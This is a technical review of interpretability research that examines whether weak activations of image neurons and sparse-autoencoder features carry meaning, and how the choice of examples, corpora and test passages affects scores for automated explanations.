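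Default labels go with activations near zero, which are not always the lowest. In a layer of another classifier, DenseNet161, activations can be negative, and the values near zero fall in cluster 3. Defaults made up 95% of the labels for cluster 3 but only 5% of those for clusters 1 and 5. A strongly negative activation in such a layer can therefore have a specific label, which a cutoff that keeps only the highest activations will miss.

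### From 31% to 85%

The share of neurons judged to respond to unrelated concepts depends heavily on the activation range. Mu and Andreas estimated it at 31% for the highest activations, while La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 neurons by hand and estimated it at about 85% over the full range. The two figures come from different studies, and La Rosa and colleagues note that the judgement is subjective and the numbers are only an indication. For example, two careful people could disagree about whether a street is related to a building or to the sky above it.

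The 85% also comes from a stricter test, which a neuron passes only if the labels in all five clusters are related. If 31% of neurons had labels that mix unrelated concepts in each range, and the ranges were independent, the share of neurons with a mixed label in at least one of the five ranges would be $1 - 0.69^5$, or 84%. The close match is probably a coincidence, because a neuron's ranges are not independent and the inspection also compared labels between ranges. Still, the stricter test could produce a jump this large by itself, so the rise from 31% to 85% is not evidence that weaker ranges are more mixed than the top one.

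Default labels also make it harder to judge whether a neuron's concepts are related. "Black OR Blue OR Grey" has nothing to do with windmills, so a judge who took the cluster 1 labels at face value would conclude that almost every neuron responds to unrelated concepts. La Rosa and colleagues judged that the remaining 15% of neurons respond to related concepts at every activation strength, which an analysis of only the top 0.5% of activations could not have shown.

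### How much the network uses each range

If weak activations were only noise, removing them should have little effect on the network. La Rosa and colleagues masked the activations in one cluster at a time and counted how often the classifier changed its prediction. As the table shows, masking clusters 2 to 5 had similar effects, and masking even cluster 1 changed 9.7% of predictions. They conclude that the full range of activations contributes to the decision.

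This is good evidence against ignoring everything below the top 0.5%, but it does not show that a weak activation matters as much as a strong one. Masking the top 0.5% alone changed 12.9% of predictions, almost as many as masking all of cluster 5, which contains it. A small number of very strong activations therefore had about the same effect as far larger groups of weaker ones.

The result for cluster 1 also shows that a default label is weak evidence that an activation range is useless. The search can find only concepts labelled in the data set, so the activations may track something unlabelled. They may also matter only as background, if later layers rely on the activations staying at their usual level.

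Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured the effect of whole images instead of parts of the range. They took ResNet-50, another image classifier, set one neuron at a time to zero, and recorded how its accuracy and loss changed on each image in ImageNet's validation set. Averaging the two changes, with signs chosen so that a positive value means the neuron helped, gives the neuron's impact $I(x)$ on image $x$. They then ranked the images by activation and calculated what share of the total impact came from the top fraction $\beta$:

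$$TI(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{x \,\in\, \text{top } \beta} |I(x)|}{\sum_{\text{all } x} |I(x)|}$$

If every image mattered equally, $TI(\beta)$ would equal $\beta$.

| Images included, strongest first | Share of impact, all layers | Share of impact, last block of layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% (15 images) | 0.26% | 0.32% |
| 0.2% (100 images) | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 2% | 10% | 14% |
| 10% | 31% | 39% |
| 50% | 77% | 85% |

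An explanation method that uses only the 100 strongest images covers 1.5% of the neuron's impact. Oikarinen and Weng cite published methods that use 15 and 100 images, and argue that neither number is enough to explain a neuron or to judge an explanation. Strongly activating images have more impact individually, but there are too few of them to dominate the total. An image in the top 0.2% has about 7.6 times the average impact, while one in the bottom half has less than half the average.

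However, the measure probably overstates the importance of ordinary images. If a neuron's activation is usually 0.5, later layers receive roughly the same contribution from it on every image. Setting the neuron to zero removes that contribution and can change the output, even on an image where 0.5 carries no information. Replacing the activation with its mean would avoid this problem, and Oikarinen and Weng use the mean as a baseline in another test. The measure also sums absolute values, so many small changes that help on one image and hurt on the next add up instead of cancelling out.

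### One formula for the whole range

The Linear Explanations method describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as "2 × dog + 1 × pet". To predict the neuron's activation on an image, the method uses a second model to estimate the probability that each concept is present, then adds up the weighted probabilities. It needs no firing threshold or clusters. Concepts with larger weights produce stronger activations, so a single formula can cover several activation ranges.

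One ResNet-50 neuron responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dogs and similar animals at lower ones. Methods that use only the most strongly activating images label it as snow and miss the dogs. Oikarinen and Weng describe these as two distinct roles, though ImageNet has a class for dog sleds, so the two concepts might be related. Another neuron responds to different kinds of bird at different activation strengths, and "bird" is a fair description of the whole range.

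Explanation methods can be compared by how well their explanations predict activations on held-out images. For ResNet-50, the average correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.12 for *Network Dissection*, 0.19 for the best earlier method and 0.38 for the better of two versions of Linear Explanations. Linear Explanations should have some advantage on this test, since it fits its weights to the full range of activations and the test covers that same range. A harder test replaces the neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measures how well this preserves the classifier's losses. Always predicting the mean scores 0 and perfect predictions score 1. Linear Explanations scored 0.07 and the earlier methods 0.02 or less, so even the best explanations captured little of what these neurons do for the classifier.

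Oikarinen and Weng object that five clusters of three concepts each leave the reader with 15 concepts that interact in complicated ways. Their own formulas use at most ten concepts, but a reader still has to work out which concepts dominate at which activation strength, while five separate labels show this directly.

### Features in language models

Most features in a sparse autoencoder are inactive on most tokens, so "the weaker part of the range" means something different for them. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic's researchers examined a few features at different activation levels, and their results shaped how researchers in the field think about weak activations.

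In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a feature for Arabic script in a one-layer language model. They chose it because software can reliably recognise Arabic characters without a language model judging each example. Arabic script made up 81% of all tokens on which the feature was active, 98% of those with activations above 5, and 25% of those on which it was barely active.

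These percentages are the recall of the explanation "Arabic script" at different strengths. Three quarters of the weakest examples are not Arabic, so someone who read only those might reject the label. But Arabic script makes up just 0.13% of the training tokens, so a token that barely activates the feature is about 190 times as likely to be Arabic as a random token. Weak activations therefore carry a lot of information, even though they are a poor guide to the label.

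Some of the remaining noise seems to be particular to this one feature. Bricken and colleagues trained a second language model from a different random start and found a very similar Arabic feature in its SAE, but that feature's activations between 0 and 1 were more specific to Arabic than the first feature's. If weak activations on other text were part of how models represent Arabic script, they should be about as common in both features.

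A low share can also come from a poor test of the concept. Another feature responds to DNA sequences, long strings of the letters A, C, G and T. Above an activation of 6, all ten randomly chosen examples were DNA. At lower activations, the software test often did not identify the text as DNA, but it misses sequences containing spaces, punctuation or missing letters, so some of these results were wrong.

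Bricken and colleagues argue that it is most important to interpret strong activations correctly because they have larger effects. In a one-layer model this is close to a mathematical fact, since a feature's contribution to the output scores is roughly proportional to its activation. For larger models, they say, the argument rests on conjectures and heuristics. They also removed the Arabic feature from passages where it was active at two different levels, one about half the other. Predictions of Arabic tokens got worse at both levels, and more so at the higher one. The lower level was still far above the weakest activations, so the experiment provides little evidence about them.

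In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) studied features of a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, that respond to concepts no simple software test can recognise. They took about 1,000 activations of each of four features chosen for being easy to interpret, and had Claude 3 Opus rate how well the text matched the feature's explanation, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). The strongest activations all matched well, and the ratings fell as activations weakened.

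One of the four features is for the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations are nearly all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones also occur on similar bridges, monuments and other tourist attractions. A feature for transit infrastructure activates weakly on mechanical instructions about which holes to put a part through. These weaker examples are related to each feature's concept, so they do not look like random errors.

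Templeton and colleagues list several possible reasons for the decline. Activation strength may represent the model's confidence that a concept is present, or a feature may activate most strongly on central examples and more weakly on related ones. The SAE may separate concepts imperfectly, and features whose directions are not quite perpendicular may interfere with each other. The explanation may also be slightly wrong in a way that shows up mainly at low activations. Weak activations would be part of the feature's meaning under the first two reasons but noise if they came from interference, and researchers cannot distinguish these possibilities from ratings alone.

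Templeton and colleagues expect the very weakest activations to be "not especially meaningful", and report that rounding activations below a threshold to zero can improve the ratings at the low end without substantially increasing the SAE's reconstruction error. The small increase in error is weaker evidence than it seems that these activations are unimportant. Reconstruction error is a sum of squares, so removing an activation a tenth as strong as another adds only about a hundredth as much error. An SAE could lose many weak but informative activations before its reconstruction error rose noticeably.

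Anthropic's argument for strong activations is compatible with Oikarinen and Weng's results, because the argument is about the effect of a single activation and the results are about the total effect over a data set. The image result also does not automatically apply to SAE features. An image neuron's activation, averaged over a whole image, is nonzero on nearly every image, so the half of images with the weakest activations can still supply 23% of the neuron's effect. A typical SAE feature is exactly zero on over 99% of tokens and has no effect on those tokens.

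### Finding the intruder in each decile

Claude 3 Opus's ratings depend on the explanation as well as the feature. If a researcher writes the explanation from strong examples, weak examples tend to match it less well, even if they share a clear pattern of their own. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose, avoids this by testing the examples in each decile against each other.

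In each intruder trial, the four genuine passages come from the same activation decile, and the intruder activates other features but not the one being tested. The active tokens in the genuine passages are highlighted, and the same number of tokens, rounded down, are highlighted at random positions in the intruder. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time. Because the genuine passages in a trial all come from one decile, a feature that responds to one pattern at high activations and another at low activations could score well at both levels.

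Paulo and Belrose did the human trials themselves, on 56 features from SAEs trained on a small language model, SmolLM2 135M. Their accuracy was 65% overall and 78% in the highest deciles. They scored over 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Each person saw only 10 to 20 trials per feature, or one or two per decile, so the human results show average accuracy across features at a given activation strength, but not how accuracy varies with strength for any single feature.

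Language models served as judges in the intruder detection test. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with human scores, though the human scores were usually somewhat higher. Accuracy fell by up to 20% from the top activation decile to the bottom, but stayed well above chance in every decile. Paulo and colleagues had also found a decline when they used written explanations. Intruder detection doesn't use such explanations, so the decline can't be due only to explanations being fitted to strong examples.

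Scores fell least in the most interpretable group of features, which averaged above 80% and stayed above 75% even in the lowest deciles. Some of this contrast comes from the grouping, because a feature can only average above 80% if it scores high in most deciles. The group therefore leaves out features that are clear at strong activations but obscure at weak ones. The result still shows that some features have recognisable weak activations, and for those a high cutoff discards good examples.

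A second experiment tested whether the pattern changes with activation strength. All five passages activated the feature, but one came from a different decile. If a feature only signals that a concept is present, passages from different deciles should look alike, and a judge picking the odd one out should be right about 20% of the time. If activation strength measures a degree, such as how angry a text is, the odd passage should be easier to spot when its decile is further from the others, whether higher or lower.

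The results fit neither prediction. With four passages from the highest decile and one from the lowest, the judge, Llama 3.1 70b, found the odd one 51% of the time. With four weak passages and one strong one, it was right only about 13% of the time, worse than guessing. A likely explanation is that strong passages resemble each other and weak ones do not, so a weak passage stands out among strong ones. When most of the passages are weak, the strong one may be the clearest example of whatever they share, and the judge picks one of the weak ones instead. If so, weak activations are more varied versions of the same pattern, similar to the central and related examples that Templeton and colleagues describe. Only one language model did this test, and its scores agreed less well with human judgement than Claude's did.

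### Intruders in a protein model

*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, by Piotr Jedryszek and Oliver Crook, applies the same task to proteins instead of text. Each example is a stretch of 33 amino acids around one of the feature's peaks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged 141 features in 5,640 trials. Its average accuracy was 34%, and 17 features reached the study's 50% cutoff.

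The positions of the highlights can reveal the intruder in such trials. In an earlier version of the study's design, the intruder's highlights were at random positions, while the genuine examples always had one at the centre. A rule that used only these positions, and not the amino acids, could find the intruder 80% of the time. Jedryszek and Crook therefore copied the highlight pattern of a genuine example onto the intruder, and the rule's accuracy dropped to 20%, the chance level. The language version also puts the intruder's highlights at random positions. Its genuine passages sometimes have several active tokens in a row, which random highlighting rarely produces, so the highlight positions may have helped its judges too.

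The feature should also be inactive on the intruder, but the protein study did not guarantee this. In 329 trials (5.8%), the feature was active somewhere in the intruder. Dropping these trials changed the average accuracy from 34.3% to 34.0% and changed the verdict for one feature. That feature had only two of its 24 trials left, and it reached the 50% cutoff because the judge got one of them right.

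The 5.8% figure depends on the firing threshold, and more trials would have failed the check with a threshold of zero. Jedryszek and Crook count a feature as active only when it reaches 60% of its maximum, so an intruder can contain weaker activations that aren't counted. When the genuine examples come from a low decile, those activations could be as strong as the ones in the genuine examples, which would make weak deciles look less interpretable than they are.

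The judge, a language model, seems to have relied mainly on which amino acids were highlighted. A simple rule that compared only those amino acids was right 36% of the time, slightly more often than the judge, and 16 of the 17 passing features also passed with the rule. In 150 trials where the intruder had the same most common highlighted amino acid as the genuine examples, the judge was right 15% of the time, no better than guessing. It could detect that a feature responds to cysteine, for example, but showed no sign of detecting where in the protein the cysteine had to be. The prompt's instruction to start with the simplest explanation may have encouraged this. Accuracy can therefore fall towards weak deciles because one obvious cue becomes less consistent, even if a subtler pattern that the judge never used stays the same.

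### Two features that look alike at the top

The protein study also has the clearest example of what a single cutoff can hide. Feature 1242 responds to the amino acid leucine and feature 484 to glutamine. At the study's threshold of 60% of maximum activation, each feature is active on less than 3% of its amino acid's occurrences, and most or all of the places where it is active contain that amino acid. Someone reading the strongest examples would describe each as a feature for one amino acid in some rare context.

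Features 1242 and 484 are very different at 15% of the maximum activation. Feature 1242 is active on half of all leucines, and 67% of the places where it is active are leucine. Feature 484 is active on half of all glutamines, but only 8% of the places where it is active are glutamine. Glutamine makes up about 4% of the amino acids in the data, so the weak activations of feature 484 are barely related to glutamine. "Leucine" is a reasonable explanation for feature 1242 over most of its range, while "glutamine" describes only the strongest activations of feature 484.

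Jedryszek and Crook divide the 17 interpretable features into seven graded and ten context-restricted ones. In the graded features, activation follows one amino acid across its whole range, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.98. In the context-restricted features, it does so only at the highest activations, and the correlations are 0.18 or lower. When they checked the explanations against databases of known protein structure and function, the claims about context held for nine of the ten context-restricted features but only two of the six graded features they could test. For the graded features, the explainer often added a context that the data did not support.

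Top-and-random sampling can also blur this distinction. Consider a simulator that uses only a feature's preferred amino acid, predicting activation wherever it occurs. On random stretches of protein, its median correlation with the true activations was 0.08 for the context-restricted features and 0.68 for the graded ones. On five top stretches and five random ones, the median for the context-restricted features rose to 0.47, and the highest correlation among them was 0.75. As in the "2001" example, the sample contains few of the inputs on which the explanation fails.

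A profile over the activation range separates the two kinds of feature, but the profile depends on how researchers divide the range. Deciles hold equal numbers of activations, unlike k-means clusters or the eight equal-width bands that Oikarinen and Weng use. Suppose a feature has 10,000 activations whose frequency falls off exponentially with strength, so that the largest is about nine times the mean. The lowest of eight equal-width bands would hold about 68% of them, or nearly seven deciles, and the highest would hold about three activations. A threshold of 60% of the maximum would keep 0.4% of the activations. An activation classed as weak in one study can therefore fall near the middle of the scale in another.

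With that caution, the evidence is against treating all weak activations as noise. Arabic script was strongly overrepresented among barely active tokens, judges could recognise weak examples of the clearest text features, and masking weak ranges changed an image classifier's predictions. The weak activations of feature 484 and the default labels of cluster 1 are equally real, and nobody could have predicted from the strongest examples which units would behave this way. A researcher who reads only strong examples can say what a unit responds to most strongly. To claim that the unit represents that concept, the researcher also has to check whether the concept is more common among weaker activations than in the data as a whole.

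## Changing which examples, and how many, the explainer sees

A unit's strongest examples depend on the corpus researchers search. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how misleading this can be by changing only the corpus. The last layer of BERT, a language model from 2018, represents a sentence as a vector of 768 numbers, and the researchers treated each number as the activation of one neuron.

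Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear but different meaning in each corpus. In the Quora corpus, its strongest examples were questions about what particular songs mean. In Wikipedia, they were sentences that opened with a date and reported an event. In online novels, they described characters taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. A researcher with only one of these corpora would have had no reason to doubt the label it suggested.

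To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues annotated sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set contained the sentences that most activated a neuron or a random selection. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neuron sets but only 14% of the random ones. Across four corpora, neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns. The results list only 25 neuron sets across all four corpora, so this average probably comes from fewer than 25 neurons.

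The annotators also saw the strongest examples for random directions in BERT's vector space, and agreed on a pattern in 82% of those sets. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to geometry. Each corpus lies in its own region of the space, and sentences that are close together tend to be similar. The ten sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to resemble each other, whatever the direction represents, and a different corpus gives a different ten. The researchers also attribute the result partly to the annotators, one of whom found an average of 0.56 patterns per direction while another found 1.6.

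Activation strength may explain some of the changes in meaning. In 62% of comparisons between two corpora, a neuron's ten strongest activations in one corpus were all higher than its ten strongest in the other, so the two sets of examples came from different parts of the neuron's range. The ranges overlapped in the other 38%.

However, reading examples from the whole activation range would not have solved the problem. For each neuron and each of 915 common words, Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether the word became steadily more or less frequent from the weakest fifth of activations to the strongest. In any single corpus, 23% to 30% of these pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% showed one in all four corpora, so most patterns visible in one corpus do not hold across all of them. The researchers recommend testing explanations on several corpora.

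SAE features should be less prone to this illusion. A BERT neuron has a value for every sentence, so any corpus has a top ten, even if those sentences are misleading. An SAE feature is zero on most text, so a corpus that lacks its concept should contain few examples that activate it.

### Strong examples or a mixture

Paulo and colleagues compared three ways of choosing examples, using more than 500 features from an SAE trained on the language model Gemma 2 9B. They had Llama 3.1 70B write explanations from a feature's strongest examples, a random sample of its active examples, or a fixed number of examples from each of several quantiles. The same model then scored the explanations on the usual 100 active and 100 inactive passages.

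Besides fuzzing and detection, they used embedding scoring, which takes less compute. A small model turns the explanation and each passage into vectors. The score is the AUC for distinguishing passages that activate the feature from passages that don't, based on how close each passage's vector is to the explanation's. The table gives the median score across features and, for fuzzing, the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the features.

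| Examples for the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding | Interquartile range, fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.64 to 0.83 |
| Random | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.68 to 0.86 |
| From quantiles | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.69 to 0.87 |
| None (random explanation) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.45 to 0.57 |

Explanations written from the strongest examples scored worst on fuzzing and detection but best on embedding, where the difference was as large as in fuzzing. The reversal may have to do with style. These explanations are more concise, and a phrase that names one topic is probably closer in embedding to passages on that topic than a long list of grammatical possibilities. Embedding scores also agreed poorly with human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.32, compared with 0.59 for detection and 0.69 for fuzzing. That is a reason to trust the fuzzing result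 more, but the best sampling method still depends on which score is used.

The interquartile ranges for fuzzing are almost five times as wide as the largest difference between sampling methods, so scores vary much more between features than between methods. This does not mean that the differences are due to chance, because a median over 500 features evens out most of that variation. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the standard error of a median is

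$$\text{SE} \approx \frac{0.93 \times \text{IQR}}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{0.93 \times 0.19}{\sqrt{500}} \approx 0.008$$

where IQR here stands for the width of the interquartile range. The difference between two medians then has a standard error of about 0.011. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the fuzzing gap of 0.04 between the strongest examples and quantile sampling, but it could account for the detection gap of 0.02. A comparison of each feature with itself under both methods would be more precise. Gaps of 0.01 mean little in any case: what seems to be the same default setup has a median fuzzing score of 0.76 in some of the paper's comparisons and 0.77 in another.

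A gap of 0.04 is still large enough to change a conclusion about SAEs. The SAE in this experiment, which has 131,000 features, scores 0.73 when the explainer sees only the strongest examples. A smaller SAE with 16,000 features also had a median fuzzing score of 0.73, apparently with the default examples. A researcher who used different examples for the two SAEs could have concluded that they were equally interpretable.

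### Two features behind the medians

Individual features can change far more than the medians. Paulo and colleagues illustrate this with two features, one that needs a broad set of examples and one that needs strongly activating ones.

| Feature | Examples for the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Buffer" | Strongest | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| "Buffer" | From the whole range | 0.95 | 0.93 |
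| Food | Strongest | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Food | Random | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The explainer wrote that one feature responds to the concept of a buffer, "something that separates, shields, or protects one thing from another", when it was given the feature's strongest examples. Its explanation was broader when it was given examples from across the activation range, adding "buff", in the sense of an enthusiast, and the television character Buffy. The random examples also include "buffet", "rebuffs" and the footballer Buffon, so the feature seems to respond to the letters "buff" in any word. Neither explanation includes this pattern, but the broader one still scored 0.95 in fuzzing, probably because its list of words was enough for the scorer to guess the rest.

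The strongest examples of the other feature mention food, often leftovers, and the explainer described them well. When shown random examples, it wrote that the active tokens often come before or after prepositions, articles and "words that signal possession or quantity". This explanation did little better than a random one.

The scores show that at least some of the food feature's weaker activations are related to food. With equal numbers of active and inactive passages, detection accuracy is the average of the share of active passages that the scorer recognises and the share of inactive passages that it rejects. Even if the scorer rejected every inactive passage, it must have recognised at least 78% of the active ones to reach 0.89. The active passages come equally from all ten deciles, so most of the random examples probably fit the food explanation too, and the explainer missed the pattern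 among the other things they had in common.

Paulo and colleagues picked these two features to illustrate opposite failures, so the examples don't show how common each failure is. Broader examples raised the detection score by 0.19 for the buffer feature and lowered it by 0.35 for the food feature. The difference of 0.02 in the median could come from many small improvements or from large gains and losses that mostly cancel out, and a researcher labeling a single feature needs to know which.

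Strong examples can also lead to explanations that are too broad. Neuronpedia described a feature of the language model Qwen3-4B as English negative contractions with "n't". *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same strong examples as Neuronpedia, but then has a language model write new sentences to test explanations. It found that this feature activates on "can't" but not at all on "won't" or "don't". If all the strong examples contain "can't", they don't rule out the other contractions.

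*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a similar problem with random examples, which can lead to explanations with good recall but poor precision. One feature is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation that covers every "stop" still gets a high score under the simulation method of Bills and colleagues. Whether the examples are strong or random, the explainer usually sees only passages that activate the feature, so it has to guess which similar passages don't.

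Writing new test sentences can find that boundary. Han and colleagues measured how often text written from an explanation activates the feature. Their refined explanations scored higher than Neuronpedia's in all twelve layers they tested, in one case by 0.67 to 0.12. But they used only ten features per layer, and counted a sentence as a success only if its activation exceeded half the maximum among the ten strongest examples. Text that activates the feature weakly counts as a failure, so this measure favours explanations of strong activations. They also measured how well the explanations predicted activations on existing text from high, medium and low parts of the range. On that measure, the improvement was at most 0.18, and in one layer there was none.

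### How the test passages affect the result

In the study by Paulo and colleagues, explanations written from the strongest examples did worse because they covered less of the range. With these explanations, the scorer was better at rejecting inactive passages but recognised fewer active ones, especially in the lower deciles. Accuracy in the lower deciles also fell with the other explanations, though less steeply. Some decline is expected with any explanation, since accuracy also fell in intruder detection, so only the additional decline can be due to the choice of examples.

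The size of this effect depends on the test passages. Each decile supplies a tenth of the active passages, so explanations that cover the whole range score better, and the random and quantile methods give the explainer examples from that same range. In July 2024, EleutherAI published an earlier version of the experiment with features from GPT-2 and Llama models. Examples from the whole range did better there too, and EleutherAI commented that "matching the train and test distribution should lead to higher scores". Paulo and colleagues say that the effect would not appear if they scored explanations only on the most strongly activating passages.

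The wine example shows how this works. "Red wine" covers 40% of the active passages and "wine" 90%, but "red wine" also matches 1,000 of the 990,000 inactive passages and "wine" 11,000. A scorer that applied both explanations perfectly would get these accuracies on tests with equal numbers of active and inactive passages:

| Active passages | Inactive passages | "Red wine" | "Wine" |
|---|---|---|---|
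| From the whole range | Random | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Strongest tenth only | Random | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| From the whole range | Half of them mention wine | 0.68 | 0.70 |

With active passages from the whole range, "wine" is ahead by 0.24. With only the strongest passages, the gap almost disappears, as Paulo and colleagues predict. A researcher who wants to explain everything that activates a feature should test the explanation on the whole range. One who agrees with Anthropic that strong activations matter most would weight the deciles differently, and could reach a different conclusion about the same explanations.

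The choice of inactive passages is harder to defend, because a random sample rarely exposes an explanation that is too broad. More than half of the passages that match "wine" do not activate the feature, but, as in the "2001" example, random sampling usually misses this because only about 1% of inactive passages mention wine. If half of them did, the two explanations would score almost the same. Paulo and colleagues note that most features are active in less than 0.1% of their data, which makes random inactive passages very diverse. EleutherAI calls random counterexamples a weak signal for precision, and experimented with taking counterexamples from features with similar decoder directions.

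Random inactive passages therefore favour broad explanations, in addition to any advantage these get from the stratified active passages. The experiment is good evidence that explanations written from mixed examples cover more of a feature's active range, but weaker evidence that they are better overall, because harder inactive passages might have reduced or reversed the difference.

### How many examples, and how long

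Paulo and colleagues also varied the number of examples in the explainer's prompt.

| Examples shown | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding | Interquartile range, fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.62 to 0.85 |
| 20 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.64 to 0.85 |
| 40 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.67 to 0.86 |
| 60 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.66 to 0.85 |

All three scores rise from 10 examples to 40 and then level off. Fuzzing and detection fall by 0.01 at 60 examples, which is too small a change to be meaningful. Going from 10 examples to 40 raises the fuzzing score by 0.03, nearly as much as switching from the strongest examples to quantile sampling. The lower end of the interquartile range for fuzzing rises by 0.05 and the upper end by 0.01, so most of the increase comes from features with low scores. Features with an obvious pattern probably need only a few examples.

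In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) also found that showing an explainer more examples brought gains they call "not substantial". They gave it the 5, 15 or 50 passages that most strongly activated each neuron or SAE feature in the smaller Gemma 2 2B. Clarity, scored from 0 to 1, measures whether text written from the explanation activates the unit more strongly than random text does. With 50 passages instead of 5, average clarity rose from 0.63 to 0.69 for neurons and from 0.56 to 0.60 for SAE features. Purity, which measures whether strong activations are exclusive to the explained concept, rose by 0.03 for neurons and 0.04 for SAE features.

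A fixed number of top examples covers less of a feature's activation range when the feature is active more often. The top 50 examples are the strongest quarter for a feature active on 200 passages, but only the strongest 0.025% for one active on 200,000. In the second case, moving from 5 examples to 50 adds almost nothing from the rest of the range. Puri and colleagues scored explanations on a wider range than the explainer saw. Boggust and colleagues used the same sampling method, which they describe as 20% top activations and the rest spread evenly over four percentile bins. Extra top examples may have added little because they were too similar to the first few.

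Prompts can also include worked examples, which show the explainer how to do the task on other features. For SAE features, increasing the number of worked examples from 0 to 20 raised clarity from 0.53 to 0.61, which was twice the gain from showing ten times as many passages. A paper that only says it used 20 examples could mean worked examples or passages.

Passage length seemed to matter less. Paulo and colleagues report no significant change in scores when they varied it, although the median embedding score ranged from 0.65 to 0.70, a slightly wider range than between sampling methods. They warn that short passages make it harder to identify features with complex activation patterns. An ablation can fail to reveal this problem if the test passages are also short, because then neither the explainer nor the scorer sees the missing context.

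They also compared two corpora, RedPajama and the Pile, and found median detection scores of 0.74 and 0.76. Similar medians don't show that a feature's explanation holds in both corpora. Neuron 221 in the BERT study could have had a different, high-scoring explanation in each corpus, and the averages would still have looked stable. To rule this out, researchers have to score explanations from one corpus on passages from another, or at least follow individual features. van der Ben and colleagues followed individual features and found that scores and rankings changed with the corpus while averages stayed much the same.

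### Combinations these experiments leave out

An ablation measures the effect of one choice while the others stay at their defaults. Paulo and colleagues compared three sampling methods and four example counts, which allow twelve combinations. If they used their usual 40 examples in the sampling comparison and quantile sampling in the count comparison, they tested six of the twelve.

One of the missing combinations is the ten strongest examples, which is what van der Ben's pipeline uses and close to the SAEBench setting. Let $Y(s, n)$ be the median score with sampling method $s$ and $n$ examples. The number of examples and the sampling method interact if

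$$\big[Y(\text{top}, 40) - Y(\text{top}, 10)\big] - \big[Y(\text{quantile}, 40) - Y(\text{quantile}, 10)\big] \neq 0$$

For fuzzing, the second bracket is about 0.03 and $Y(\text{top}, 40)$ is 0.73, but $Y(\text{top}, 10)$ is unknown. If the two effects add up, $Y(\text{top}, 10)$ is about 0.70. However, the strongest examples tend to resemble each other, so ten may show the pattern as clearly as forty, which would make $Y(\text{top}, 10)$ about 0.73. Ten quantile examples include only about one per decile, so a single unusual passage could mislead the explainer. Showing more examples may therefore help mainly when they are varied.

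EleutherAI's earlier experiment varied both which examples the explainer saw and how many. It compared the strongest 10, 20 and 40 examples with random samples of the same sizes, and also tried samples from the top 200 and a half-and-half mixture. EleutherAI drew conclusions about the source of the examples but did not discuss whether their number matters more for one source than for another.

The best way to choose examples may also depend on the explainer model. Paulo and colleagues say that scores level off with more examples, "at least with the explainer model we used". When they changed the explainer but kept the examples the same, the median fuzzing score was 0.70 with Llama 8B, 0.76 with Llama 70B and 0.75 with Claude, so using a larger model also seems to stop helping at some point. But they used only one way of choosing examples in this comparison. A stronger model might find the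 food pattern in the random passages where Llama 70B missed it, and a weaker one might do best with the most strongly activating examples.

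## Experiments that vary several pipeline choices and divide up the variance

A factorial experiment tests every combination of options for two or more choices. It needs more runs than changing one choice at a time, but it can show whether the effect of one choice depends on another. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, ran a small factorial experiment on the test passages for simulation.

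Chen found that simulation scores for features of GPT-2 small averaged 0.478 on the passages Neuronpedia stores and 0.331 on passages cut from ordinary web text. Most of Neuronpedia's passages have the feature's strongest activation in the middle, so a scorer could do well just by predicting that the middle token is active. These passages are also shorter, at 17 tokens instead of 64, which could also explain the higher scores. To separate the two explanations, Chen took 43 features and cut the same examples in four ways.

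| Position of the strongest activation | 17 tokens | 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0.462 | 0.380 |
| Random | 0.471 | 0.385 |

Short passages raise the score by 0.084 on average, while centring lowers it by 0.006. The interaction is the difference between the length effects in the two rows:

$$(0.462 - 0.380) - (0.471 - 0.385) = -0.004$$

The 95% interval for the interaction between length and centring runs from −0.017 to 0.009, so there is no sign that the effect of length depends on centring. Length accounts for more than half of the original gap, and centring for none of it. The rest may come from the share of inactive passages, which was 20% in one set and 50% in the other. Chen used only one scorer, a commercial model called Jev that picks from a list of answers, and another scorer might make more use of the position.

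With many choices, researchers can also estimate how much of the spread in scores goes with each one. This is a variance decomposition. In its simplest form, each score is a sum of separate effects:

$$s = \mu + \alpha_{\text{feature}} + \beta_{\text{corpus}} + \gamma_{\text{draw}} + \delta_{\text{explainer}} + \epsilon_{\text{SAE}}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, and the share for corpus, for example, is the variance of $\beta$ divided by the total variance. Shares put all the choices on one scale, so researchers can rank them. They can't do this with separate ablations that use different settings and features. The ranking depends on which settings the researchers try, so adding a corpus of computer code to three corpora of ordinary prose will probably raise the share for corpus.

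### Five experiments on two models

The largest study of this kind is the one by van der Ben and colleagues, who varied four pipeline choices and the SAE itself.

| Choice | Settings | Features (Pythia-160M / Apertus-8B) |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | The Pile, C4, Wikipedia, GitHub code | 190 / 189 active in all four |
| Draw of examples | Five random sets of 10 from the top 100 | 239 / 159 |
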